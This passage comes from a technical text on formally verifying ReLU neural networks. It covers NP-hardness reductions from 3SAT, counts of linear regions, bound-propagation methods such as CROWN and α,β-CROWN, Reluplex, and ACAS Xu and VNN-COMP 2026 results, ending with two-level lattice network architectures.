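The first half of the NP-completeness proof must show that the question is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate, since a computer can run it through the network and check the output. But a certificate must have polynomial length, and they gave no limit on the number of digits a counterexample might need. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on-off pattern of the neurons, which takes one bit per ReLU. The network is linear for a given pattern, so a linear program can find a counterexample with that pattern or show that none exists. This also shows that if a counterexample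 exists, there is one of polynomial length, because a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution also has one of polynomial length.

If the answer is "no", the property is true and there is no counterexample to write down. No known kind of certificate is short for every true property, so a proof of safety may be far longer than a counterexample.

### From a logical formula to a network

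The second half of the proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3SAT, into a verification query. A 3SAT formula has variables that are true or false, and clauses that each offer three alternatives. Sälzer and Lange use this example (with different numbering):

(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄)

The problem is to decide whether some choice of truth values makes every clause true.

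Katz and colleagues represent true by 1 and false by 0, so "not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause with alternatives a, b and c becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

which is 1 if at least one alternative is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up the clauses. For the example, the sum reaches 3 exactly when all three clauses are true, so the query asks whether the output can be 3.

However, the network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. If every input is 1/2, each clause has a + b + c = 3/2 and counts as true, whatever the formula. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs by computing max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x + ε − 1) for each input x and requiring the result to lie between 0 and a small ε. They intended this to allow only values within ε of 0 or 1. But at x = 1/2 the result is 0, which is allowed, and Sälzer and Lange point out that every other x between 0 and 1 passes as well.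 They replace the test with

max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2

which equals |x − 1/2| − 1/2 and is zero only at 0 and 1. (Katz and colleagues also corrected this half of the proof in an extended version of their paper.)

Sälzer and Lange then fit the whole construction into a single hidden layer with one output. For the example, the network computes

y = |x₁ − 1/2| + |x₂ − 1/2| + |x₃ − 1/2| + |x₄ − 1/2| − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) − max(0, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) − max(0, x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

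Each of the four absolute values takes two ReLUs and each of the three clauses takes one, for a total of eleven ReLUs. With inputs between 0 and 1, the absolute values add up to at most 2, and they reach 2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The last three terms can only lower the output, and each does so when its clause is false. The output therefore reaches 2 exactly when the inputs are a solution of the formula. For example, (0, 1, 0, 1) is a solution, while (0, 0, 0, 0) makes the first clause false and gives an output of 1.

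The requirement "the output stays below 2" is true exactly when the formula has no solution. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network needs 2n + m ReLUs and the limit is n/2. A computer can build this network in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time verifier would also solve 3SAT in polynomial time.

### What follows for a particular network

NP-completeness concerns how the worst-case running time over all networks grows with network size. It doesn't determine how long a verifier needs for one network with 300 ReLUs. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, yet solvers often settle industrial formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables because those formulas have structure the solvers can exploit. Trained networks may also have helpful structure, such as many stable neurons.

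Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for simple networks in which every weight and bias is 0, c or −d, where c and d can be any fixed positive rational numbers. If the number of ReLUs is fixed at k, the network has at most 2ᵏ patterns and the check takes polynomial time, however many inputs the network has, but this guarantee has no practical value for k = 300.

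The reduction also uses one network input per logical variable. A formula with five variables has only 32 assignments, so the proof gives no reason to expect that a network with five inputs is hard to verify. Ferlez and Shoukry therefore fix the number of inputs and study how the computation needed for verification grows with the number of neurons (*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, 2020).

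### Counting regions

Each ReLU in a layer that receives two inputs switches along a straight line. With d inputs, it switches along a *hyperplane*, a flat surface with d − 1 dimensions. In a network with one hidden layer, these hyperplanes cut the input space into the network's regions.

Let r(n, d) be the largest number of parts that n hyperplanes can produce in d dimensions. The last hyperplane to be added creates one new part for every existing part that it cuts in two. To count these cuts, look at the new hyperplane itself. It has d − 1 dimensions, and the other n − 1 hyperplanes divide it into at most r(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, one for each cut. This gives

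r(n, d) = r(n − 1, d) + r(n − 1, d − 1)

and, applied repeatedly,

r(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For a layer of 50 ReLUs, which has 2⁵⁰ or about 1.1 quadrillion on-off patterns, the formula gives the following limits:

| Inputs | Most regions |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 51 |
| 2 | 1,276 |
| 5 | 2,369,936 |
| 10 | about 13.4 billion |
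| 50 | about 1.1 quadrillion |

With five inputs, at most one pattern in 475 million can occur. A verifier can use linear programs to discard the impossible patterns early, as in the construction of the regional format. If it adds the neurons one at a time and tests both states in every region found so far, it solves at most about 36.5 million linear programs for 50 neurons, which takes about ten hours at a thousand per second. It then checks the property with one or more further linear programs per region.

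For a fixed number of inputs d, the maximum number of regions grows roughly like nᵈ/d!, which is polynomial in the number of neurons n. With five inputs, doubling the layer from 50 to 100 neurons multiplies this maximum by about 33 but multiplies the number of possible activation patterns by 2⁵⁰. Ferlez and Shoukry use this count of regions to prove that verification takes polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, though the degree of the polynomial rises with the number of inputs.

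In a deeper network, the surfaces where later neurons switch can bend only at the borders between the earlier layers' regions. Inside one region they are flat, so each new layer divides every existing region into at most r(n, d) parts. A network with h hidden layers of n neurons therefore has at most r(n, d)ʰ regions. For an ACAS Xu network, with six layers of 50 neurons, this limit is about 1.8 × 10³⁸. Having only five inputs rules out nearly all of the roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ on/off patterns of the 300 neurons, but 10³⁸ regions are still far too many to list.

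A network can have far fewer regions than the formula gives. Preto and Finger's random networks with ten inputs and five hidden layers of ten neurons had at most 1,852 regions. For that architecture, the formula gives 2⁵⁰, which is also the number of possible activation patterns.

### More inputs and more layers

An algorithm that takes about nᵈ steps becomes impractical after a few more inputs, because each one multiplies the number of steps by about n. An algorithm that takes 2ᵈ · n² steps would scale much better, because d doesn't affect the exponent of n. For n = 1,000 and d = 5, it would take 32 million steps instead of 10¹⁵. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* in d if it has an algorithm of this kind, with any function of d in place of 2ᵈ and any fixed power of the problem size in place of n².

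*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that verification is almost certainly not fixed-parameter tractable, even with one hidden layer. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that 3SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables, the exponent in the running time must grow at least in proportion to d. The constant of proportionality is open, so an exponent of d/2 would not contradict the theorem.

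For the proof, they translate a problem about graphs into a network. Each node of the graph has one of k colours, and the question is whether one can choose a node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes are connected. The obvious method tries every combination, and under the Exponential Time Hypothesis no method can do much better as k grows. The network has only one input per colour:

1. Give every node a whole number, such that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21 work for six nodes.
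2. For each colour, add a function of that colour's input with a narrow spike of height 1 at the number of each node of the colour. A spike takes three ReLUs.
3. For each pair of colours, add a function with a spike wherever the two inputs add up to the sum for a connected pair of nodes. Because the sums are all different, each sum identifies one pair.

With three colours, there are three functions for the nodes and three for the connections. If nodes 1, 4 and 13 have different colours, the input (1, 4, 13) selects them, and the output is 6 if all three connections exist and at most 5 otherwise. The maximum over all inputs is therefore 6 if some three nodes of different colours are all connected to each other, and at most 5 if not. A verifier that needed little extra computation for additional inputs would therefore also need little for additional colours.

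(The zonotopes in the title are polytopes made by adding line segments together. For a network with one hidden layer and no biases, asking whether the output can be positive is the same as asking whether one zonotope extends outside another.)

Additional layers have a similar effect. Listing the regions takes about n^(h·d) steps, and Froese and colleagues show that this is essentially optimal too. Without a limit on the number of layers, verification is NP-hard even for a network with a single input. In their construction, that input is a large number whose digits encode many choices. The first layers extract the digits one after another, and the remaining layers evaluate a logical formula on them. Enumeration therefore takes polynomial time only if the number of inputs and the number of layers are both fixed.

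A computer can decide in polynomial time whether a network with one hidden layer outputs zero for every real input, regardless of the number of inputs. An engineer could use this to check whether two such networks compute the same function, by placing them side by side and subtracting their outputs. Deciding whether a network always outputs zero becomes NP-hard with two hidden layers.

### Approximate answers are hard too

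Finding an estimate of a network's maximum output that is guaranteed to be within any given factor of the true value is also NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues add that the exponent in the running time again has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

Approximating the network's maximum output is also hard. In the three-colour case, subtracting 5 from the output makes the maximum 1 if the graph problem has a solution and at most 0 if it doesn't. An algorithm that always achieved at least 1% of the true maximum would find a positive output exactly when a solution exists, so it would solve the graph problem. Allowing a fixed absolute error doesn't help, because multiplying the output weights by 1,000 widens the gap between the two outcomes from 1 to 1,000.

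This limits how tight a relaxation can be. For network E, the relaxation allowed a value of about 1.63, while the true maximum was 3/4. Unless P equals NP, for every relaxation solvable in polynomial time and any chosen factor, there are networks on which the relaxation's bound exceeds the true maximum by more than that factor. A relaxation may still be tight enough for a particular network.

The *Lipschitz constant*, the greatest rate at which the output can change as the input moves, is also hard to compute. A tester would need it to bound the output between sampled inputs. Froese and colleagues prove that computing it exactly is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, and that approximating it within any factor is NP-hard for networks with two. They found an exception for networks whose weights after the first layer are all nonnegative, which makes the output a convex function of the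 inputs. If distance is measured as the largest change in any one input, 2ᵈ linear programs are enough for d inputs, or 32 for five. However, few controllers are convex functions of their inputs.

### Small encodings and easy checks

The mixed-integer encoding and Preto and Finger's newer logical formulas are both polynomial in the size of the network. Their small size does not remove the exponential difficulty, just as the 3SAT formula is short but can still be hard to solve. Daniele Mundici proved in 1987 that satisfiability in Łukasiewicz logic is NP-complete, so a solver for Preto and Finger's formulas faces the same worst case as a solver for the original network.

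With the lattice form, the hard step is converting the network. Once a network is in max-min form, checking an upper limit takes one linear program per term, which is polynomial time in the size of the form. A polynomial-time method for converting every network into this form would therefore make 3SAT solvable in polynomial time, so no such method exists unless P equals NP.

For some networks, the form itself is too large to write down. The first part of the 3SAT network computes

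|x₁ − 1/2| + |x₂ − 1/2| + ... + |xₙ − 1/2|

with 2n ReLUs. Around each corner of the input box, it follows a different linear piece, so there are 2ⁿ pieces, and every max-min form has to contain them all. For n = 50, that means 100 neurons and about 1.1 quadrillion linear pieces. Depth can have the same effect with a single input, as in the zigzag function that doubles its number of pieces with each additional copy. Ferlez and Shoukry raise this problem for two-level lattice networks, whose layers compute a lattice form directly. With a fixed number of inputs, such a network takes polynomial time to verify in terms of its own size, but it may need exponentially more neurons than the deep network it replaces. On the other hand, it has to store each linear function only once, even if the function applies in many separate regions.

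A small max-min form doesn't make every check easy, either. The 3SAT example gives

f(x) = max( min(1 − x₁, 1 − x₂, 1 − x₃), min(x₁, 1 − x₂, x₃), min(x₂, 1 − x₃, 1 − x₄) )

with one minimum for each clause. The value of f is below 1/2 exactly when every minimum contains an entry below 1/2. Reading inputs above 1/2 as true and the others as false then makes every clause true. Conversely, a solution of the formula gives f = 0. The lower limit "f is at least 1/2" thus holds exactly when the formula has no solution, so checking a lower limit on a max-min form is as hard as 3SAT.

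| Representation | Size compared with the network | Work for an upper limit | Work for a lower limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed-integer constraints | Polynomial | Exponential in the worst case, as far as anyone knows | Same |
| Łukasiewicz formulas with side conditions | Polynomial | Exponential in the worst case, as far as anyone knows | Same |
| List of regions | Can be exponential | One linear program per region | One linear program per region |
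| Max-min form | Can be exponential | One linear program per term | Can be as hard as 3SAT |
| Min-max form | Can be exponential | Can be as hard as 3SAT | One linear program per term |

### Activations that are not piecewise linear

Sälzer and Lange's proof that verification is in NP also covers other piecewise-linear activations, such as a ReLU with an upper limit. The certificate records which linear piece each neuron uses. A smooth activation such as the hyperbolic tangent has no finite list of linear pieces, so this proof does not apply. Queries about networks with this activation involve the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked in the mid-twentieth century whether an algorithm can decide all statements about the real numbers that contain this function, and the answer is still unknown.

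An engineer can replace the smooth function with a piecewise-linear approximation whose error is known. Between −3 and 3, 12 straight segments of equal width stay within 0.025 of the hyperbolic tangent, and 24 stay within about 0.006. If the query allows each neuron's output to lie anywhere within this distance of the segments, an "unsatisfiable" result still proves the property for the original network. A reported counterexample may be false, so the engineer has to run it through the original network. More segments reduce the error but give the solver more cases to check. Preto and Finger likewise suggest approximate logical formulas for such networks.

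A smooth function causes less trouble if it appears only at the output. The hyperbolic tangent always increases, so for any limit c between −1 and 1, tanh(z) ≤ c holds exactly when z ≤ artanh(c), where artanh is the inverse function. The engineer can therefore remove the final function and verify z against artanh(c), rounded down to be safe.

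## Running the check: bounds, relaxations and case splits

A verifier usually begins by looking for a counterexample, because finding one settles the query at once. If the search fails, the verifier computes bounds for every neuron, replaces the unstable ReLUs with a relaxation, and tests whether the relaxation alone proves the property. If it doesn't, the verifier splits the query into smaller ones and repeats the process on each. This procedure, called *branch and bound*, ends when the verifier has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample in one.

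A function with a single input is enough to show the steps:

g(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1/2), with x between −1 and 1

The function g is 0 for negative x, rises to 1/2 at x = 1/2, and stays there. We want to prove that g is at most 0.6. We write h₁ and h₂ for the two ReLU outputs, and z₁ = x and z₂ = x − 1/2 for their inputs.

### Searching for a counterexample

The usual search method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It starts from a random input and uses the network's gradient to make a small change that brings the output closer to a violation. If the new input is outside the permitted set, PGD moves it back in. It then repeats the process from the new input.

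Suppose the property is that g is at most 0.4, which is false. At x = 0.1 the slope is 1, so a search that starts there moves right and raises g until it passes 0.4. A search that starts at x = −0.5 never moves, because the slope there is 0. Verifiers therefore restart the search from many points. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of image queries whose designers used PGD, with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each, to remove the false properties.

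PGD can still miss counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that relies on PGD to search for them, found 38 of the 47 that other tools found in the ACAS Xu networks.

### Interval bounds and linear programs

Interval arithmetic gives bounds with the least computation. For g, it bounds h₁ between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 1/2, so g is at most 1 − 0 = 1. No input reaches this bound, because h₁ = 1 requires x = 1 and h₂ = 0 requires x ≤ 1/2.

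Network E has the same problem. Its property requires an output of at most 3/4 whenever x₂ − x₁ is at least 1/4, but the earlier interval bounds (z₁ ≤ 3/4 and z₂ ≤ 1) let the sum before clipping reach 9/4. Clipping lowers this bound to 1, which holds for every input and so is too weak to prove the property.

As shown earlier, one linear program that includes the condition x₂ − x₁ ≥ 1/4 fixes h₁ at 0. Its multipliers, 4/3 and 1/3, prove it:

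0 − z₁ = (4/3)(x₂ − x₁ − 1/4) + (1/3)(1 − x₂)

Both brackets are nonnegative, so z₁ can't be positive. With the first neuron off, the output can't exceed 3/4.

Computing both bounds for every neuron in an ACAS Xu network with linear programs would take 600 programs, two per neuron, and a verifier would have to solve them again after every split. Most tools therefore use a method that gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic and runs faster than linear programming.

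### What the triangle relaxation can prove

The *triangle relaxation* confines each unstable ReLU to the triangle described earlier, whose upper edge is h = u(z − l)/(u − l), where l and u are the bounds on z. No convex set that contains all true pairs (z, h) is smaller. For the first neuron of g, l = −1 and u = 1, so h₁ can be as large as (x + 1)/2. The second neuron's output can be as small as max(0, x − 1/2), its true value. The relaxation therefore allows g to reach the maximum of

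(x + 1)/2 − max(0, x − 1/2)

which is 3/4, at x = 1/2. This is better than the interval bound of 1 but doesn't prove that g is at most 0.6. It doesn't refute the property either. The verifier can evaluate g at x = 1/2, and gets 1/2.

### Backward linear bounds

The CROWN family of methods bounds a network's output without solving a linear program. It gives each unstable ReLU one upper line and one lower line, then substitutes these lines into the expression for the output, working backwards from the last layer until only the network's inputs remain. For an upper bound, it uses a neuron's upper line if the neuron's output has a positive coefficient in the expression at that point, and the lower line if the coefficient is negative.

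The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. For the lower line, any αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, because max(0, z) is never below it. In g, h₁ has a positive coefficient and h₂ a negative one, so

g ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 1/2) = (1/2 − α)x + (1 + α)/2

The right-hand side is linear in x, so its maximum is at x = −1 or x = 1. The result depends on how the method chooses α:

| Choice of lower line | α for the second neuron | Bound on g |
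| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 if −l ≥ u, otherwise 1 (DeepPoly and one version of CROWN) | 0 | 1 |
| Parallel to the upper line, u/(u − l) (Fast-Lin) | 1/4 | 7/8 |
| Tuned for this query (α-CROWN) | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The first choice minimizes the area between the two lines, but in this example its bound is no better than the interval bound. α-CROWN adjusts every α by gradient steps to improve the bound. The bound is valid at every step, so the verifier can stop after any of them.

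The lines depend on l and u, which a verifier finds by treating each hidden neuron as if it were the output and running the same backward substitution from there. The whole computation consists of matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do for many subproblems at once.

Tuning stops at 3/4, the value the linear program gave. The lines come from the triangle's inequalities, so methods that use only these lines can never give a tighter bound than a linear program with all the triangles. Researchers call this limit the *convex relaxation barrier*. A verifier can get past it by splitting into cases or by using a relaxation that involves more variables than a single neuron's z and h.

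### Splitting the query

Splitting g at x = 0 proves the property. For x ≤ 0, both neurons are off, so g = 0. For x ≥ 0, the first neuron is on and h₁ is exactly x, so only the second neuron needs relaxing. This gives g ≤ x − max(0, x − 1/2) ≤ 1/2. Both bounds are below 0.6.

The error in the relaxation can guide the choice of where to split. At x = 1/2, where the relaxation reached 3/4, h₁ was 3/4 instead of its true value of 1/2, while h₂ had its true value of 0. The whole error came from the first neuron, which switches at x = 0.

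Splitting at x = 1/2, where the second neuron switches, tightens the bound on g only if the verifier recomputes the first neuron's bounds. If it keeps the old bounds of −1 and 1, the bound on g is still 3/4 in both halves. In the left half, recomputing reduces the upper bound on z₁ to 1/2, which lowers the upper line to (x + 1)/3 and the bound on g to 1/2. In the right half, the first neuron is always on, and the bound on g is again 1/2.

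A verifier can also succeed with weak bounds if it makes enough splits. Interval arithmetic proves that g is at most 0.6 with five pieces, one from −1 to 0.6 and four of width 0.1 from there to 1. However many pieces are used, it cannot prove that g is at most 1/2, which is also true, because every piece to the right of 1/2 gives a bound of 1/2 plus its own width. Properties that hold by only a small margin therefore need many splits to prove this way.

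In g, splitting an input and splitting a neuron have the same effect, but in larger networks they differ. An *input split* divides the range of one input and tightens the bounds of all neurons that depend on that input. Halving all five input ranges of an ACAS Xu query gives 32 boxes, but halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image gives about 10²³⁶. A *neuron split* assumes z ≥ 0 in one branch and z ≤ 0 in the other, so it gives two branches whatever the number of inputs. Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, no relaxation remains, so neuron splitting with exact linear programs at the end is complete.

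The assumption z ≥ 0 usually restricts a combination of inputs rather than the range of a single input, so a method that keeps only ranges would lose it. β-CROWN adds the assumption to the linear bound with a nonnegative multiplier β, as the proof for E did with the condition x₂ − x₁ ≥ 1/4 and the multiplier 4/3. It also tunes these multipliers by gradient steps. The verifier α,β-CROWN is named after the two sets of tuned numbers.

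### Relaxations tighter than the triangle

The triangle only considers the weighted sum z that enters a neuron and ignores how the separate inputs produce it. Take a neuron that computes

h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1

Its sum lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle relaxation gives h ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2. At the input (1, 0), this bound allows h to be 1/2, although its true value is 0. The inequalities h ≤ x₁ and h ≤ x₂ also hold for every input, and together they force h to be 0 at that point.

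Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues give the complete list of such inequalities for any single ReLU with a box of inputs in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*. They prove that these inequalities together give the tightest convex relaxation of that neuron, and that the triangle relaxation's extra error can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. By their formula, a neuron with 50 inputs may need up to about 3 quadrillion inequalities. But for any point outside the relaxation, an algorithm can find the most violated inequality in time proportional to the number of inputs, so a verifier can add inequalities only as needed.

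They used this in a linear-programming method and in a faster method based on backward substitution. In their experiments on image networks, even the faster method verified more queries than the best possible method limited to triangles. Neither method improves the bound of 3/4 for g, because the error there comes from relaxing the two neurons separately. Both neurons have x as their only input, so the tightest relaxation of each is the triangle.

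A relaxation based on products can link them. Let p = h₁ − x and q = h₂ − x + 1/2 be the amounts by which the two ReLU outputs exceed their inputs. None of h₁, h₂, p and q is negative. Each ReLU outputs either 0 or its input, so h₁p = 0 and h₂q = 0. Since q − p = 1/2 − g, multiplying out gives

(1/2 − g)/2 = (q − p)² + h₁q + h₂p

Nothing on the right can be negative, so g is at most 1/2. This proves the exact maximum without a case split or any bounds on x.

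A *doubly non-negative program* can find proofs of this kind automatically. It replaces every product of two variables with a new unknown and arranges the unknowns in a matrix. It requires each entry to be nonnegative, as h₁q and h₂p are in the proof, and the matrix to be positive semidefinite, which guarantees that squares such as (q − p)² are nonnegative. The program is convex, but with 300 ReLUs the matrix has more than 45,000 different entries, and linear bounds take far less computation.

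Unless P equals NP, no relaxation solvable in polynomial time can be close to the true maximum for every network (see the previous section), so verifiers that must give a definite answer still split the problem into cases. α,β-CROWN combines relaxation with case splitting by using *cutting planes*, extra inequalities that tighten its linear bounds, within branch and bound.

### Reluplex and Marabou

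Reluplex, the 2017 solver by Katz and colleagues, postpones splitting for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs the values that violate a bound or an equation, one at a time. Reluplex also lets the trial values violate ReLUs temporarily, and repairs these violations in the same way.

Their example is a network that computes y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The query asks for an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1. With z₁ = x and z₂ = −x, the search runs as follows:

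1. Set every variable to 0. The output y is too small, so raise it to 0.5.
2. The equation y = h₁ + h₂ no longer holds. Set h₁ to 0.5.
3. Now h₁ = 0.5 but z₁ = 0, which violates the first ReLU. Raise z₁ to 0.5.
4. The equations z₁ = x and z₂ = −x require x = 0.5 and z₂ = −0.5.
5. All bounds, equations and ReLUs now hold, so x = 0.5 is the answer.

Reluplex never had to split either neuron. It splits a neuron only after repairing the same ReLU five times. It also tightens bounds while searching, and Katz and colleagues often saw that after splits on about 10% of the neurons, the new bounds determined whether each of the others was active or inactive. When a branch fails, Reluplex identifies the earlier split that caused the contradiction and can undo several splits at once.

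The Reluplex paper compares its solver with five existing ones on eight simple, satisfiable queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Two general SMT solvers, CVC4 and Z3, solved none, and two others, Yices and MathSAT, solved two each. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out on the rest. According to its logs, it needed case splits only on the queries that timed out. Reluplex solved all eight in between 2 and 93 seconds.

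Marabou (2019) is the successor to Reluplex, built by an overlapping team. That team extended the first four ACAS Xu properties to all 45 networks, and the competition still uses this version of the benchmark. Marabou was not entered in 2026.

### The ACAS Xu results in 2017 and 2026

Reluplex spent about 244 hours on the ten properties, not counting queries that timed out. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 queries in the competition's version of the benchmark, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The table compares Reluplex with one of them, PyRAT, from the French research organisation CEA-List. Reluplex's times and splits are averages per solved network.

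| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Splits | Result in 2026 | PyRAT, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 hours (4 timeouts) | 37,000 | 45 proved | 1 to 3 seconds |
| 2, where proved | 8 minutes | 88,000 | 6 proved | 2 to 25 seconds |
| 2, where violated | 39 minutes | 8,100 | 39 violated | 0.5 to 6 seconds |
| 3 | 11 minutes | 1,200 | 42 proved, 3 violated | about 1 second |
| 4 | 5 minutes | 570 | 42 proved, 3 violated | about 1 second |
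| 5 | 5.4 hours | 59,000 | Proved | 3 seconds |
| 6 | 50 hours | 548,000 | Proved | 10 seconds |
| 7 | Timeout | – | Violated | 2 seconds |
| 8 | 11 hours | 117,000 | Violated | 1 second |
| 9 | 28 hours | 227,000 | Proved | 2 seconds |
| 10 | 5.5 hours | 89,000 | Proved | 2 seconds |

Ladner and colleagues number the queries without naming their properties, so the 2026 columns are based on the assumption that the numbers follow the order of the properties. The results fit this assumption well. In particular, under it the violations of properties 3 and 4 fall on the same three networks, which Katz and colleagues had left out of their tests. These six violations are not new faults, because the two properties were never meant to apply to those networks.

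Property 7 rules out strong turns when the loss of vertical separation is 100 seconds away. Reluplex could not determine whether the property holds. α,β-CROWN showed that it is false by finding a counterexample in 0.37 seconds, but seven of the 13 tools in the competition found none.

Newer hardware accounts for some of the speed-up. PyRAT ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a GPU, and its times exclude start-up, which took another 7.5 seconds. The verifier nnenum also proved all 139 true properties within the time limit, using 64 virtual processors and no GPU. In 2017, the difference between five minutes for property 4 and 50 hours for property 6 was not due to hardware. Property 4 covers a small box of inputs close to the ownship, in which many neurons are presumably stable. Property 6 fixes the intruder's relative heading almost exactly but lets the distance, the angle to the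 intruder and both speeds vary widely, and it took almost a thousand times as many splits.

SuperSimple computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds once and never splits. On these networks it proved 54 of the 139 true properties, so the other 85 needed splits or a stronger method.

### The 2026 competition

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. A tool could earn up to 100 points on each benchmark, and a wrong answer cost as much as 15 correct ones earned. The first five places went to the tools in the top rows here, while SuperSimple came ninth of 13:

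| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Share of queries solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 78% |
| NNV | 1,150 | 59% |
| SuperSimple | 665 | 46% |

As in the previous year, the best tools combined linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound. Vibecheck was a newcomer whose developers produced the code in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

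The 94% needs some caution. Almost a third of all queries concern small text classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved every one of them. Without these queries, its share falls to 91%. The results also vary a great deal between benchmarks, and network size explains little of the variation:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
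| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 4 | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet images | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | about 150,000 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but some of its 18 queries change only one pixel, which leaves most neurons stable. The designers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks removed the queries that plain CROWN could prove. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 queries on another benchmark, which deliberately includes queries that it had previously run on for 1,000 seconds without an answer. These percentages therefore reflect how the organisers and designers chose the queries as much as what verifiers can do with a typical network.

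The traffic-sign results are the most relevant to road vehicles, and they are discouraging. The tools found counterexamples for all 36 queries they solved, so they didn't prove robustness for any image. The networks use binary weights and activations to save memory, and few verifiers handle these well, so the results don't show that every sign recogniser is this fragile.

The competition also included 100 networks built from 3SAT formulas, much like the networks in the previous section's hardness proof. Four tools solved all of them, but the formulas had at most 100 variables, which is small for modern satisfiability solvers. Networks built from larger formulas could still be too hard for every tool.

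### Choosing a method and dealing with timeouts

For a collision-avoidance network with only a few inputs, splitting the input region into smaller boxes is a good first choice. The number of boxes stays manageable, bounds that take little compute tighten quickly as the boxes shrink, and each box has a physical meaning that an engineer can check. PyRAT uses input splits for small networks and neuron splits for larger ReLU networks. For image networks, neuron splits and tuned linear bounds on a GPU are a good starting point. If a network has many inputs but few unstable neurons, a mixed-integer solver with tight bounds can also work well, and α,β-CROWN uses one for some smaller networks.

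The number of inputs is only a rough guide. One benchmark, on the stability of a simulated quadrotor, has just six inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 of its queries, but PyRAT proved none of the 68 true properties.

A timeout leaves the property undecided, and property 7 shows why an engineer shouldn't assume that an undecided property is probably true. A longer time limit may help less than expected, since each extra level of splits can double the work. Running a different verifier is often more useful. In the benchmark of deliberately hard image queries, α,β-CROWN solved more queries overall, but Vibecheck took about four seconds to find one counterexample that α,β-CROWN missed.

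If several tools fail, the engineer can divide the input set by hand, such as into ranges of distance and angle, and run each part as a separate query. Any proofs that succeed still hold for their parts, and the unproved parts show where the difficulty lies, which may be a narrow band where two advisories have nearly equal scores. The aircraft could then use the lookup table or a simple hand-written rule in that band, provided that the software that switches between the network and this fallback is correct.

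Partial bounds are useful too. A verifier that stops before splitting g has failed to prove a limit of 0.6, but it has proved a limit of 0.75. If the rest of the system can tolerate 0.75, the engineer can adopt that as the requirement and justify it without referring to the timeout.

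## Choosing a network that is cheap to check

The previous sections covered fast ways to check a finished network. A designer who hasn't trained the network yet can instead choose an architecture that makes checking easy. James Ferlez and Yasser Shoukry have developed this idea for two-level lattice (TLL) networks, which are ReLU networks whose layers compute a lattice form directly.

### The layers of a TLL network

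A TLL network with one output works in four stages:

1. A linear layer computes N linear functions ℓ₁ to ℓ_N of the inputs.
2. Selector matrices, which contain only zeros and ones, copy these functions into M groups. The list of functions in group j is its *selector set* sⱼ.
3. A minimum network finds the smallest value in each group.
4. A maximum network finds the largest of the M minimums.

The output is therefore a max-min form with N linear functions and M terms. ReLUs compute the minimums and maximums in pairs:

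min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b)

max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a)

If a is larger than b, the ReLU in the first formula outputs the difference, and subtracting that from a leaves b. Otherwise the ReLU outputs 0 and a remains. Larger groups are compared in pairs, and the results are paired again until one is left, so a group of 64 functions takes six rounds. A network with several outputs is a set of single-output networks side by side.

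Network E from the earlier sections has a lattice form with three terms, so a TLL network with N = 4 and M = 3 can compute it:

| Stage | Contents for E |
| --- | --- |
| Linear functions | ℓ₁ = 1/2, ℓ₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 1, ℓ₃ = (7/3)x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, ℓ₄ = 1 |
| Selector sets | {1}, {2, 4}, {3, 4} |
| Minimums | m₁ = ℓ₁, m₂ = ℓ₄ − max(0, ℓ₄ − ℓ₂), m₃ = ℓ₄ − max(0, ℓ₄ − ℓ₃) |
| Maximum | p = m₂ + max(0, m₃ − m₂), y = m₁ + max(0, p − m₁) |

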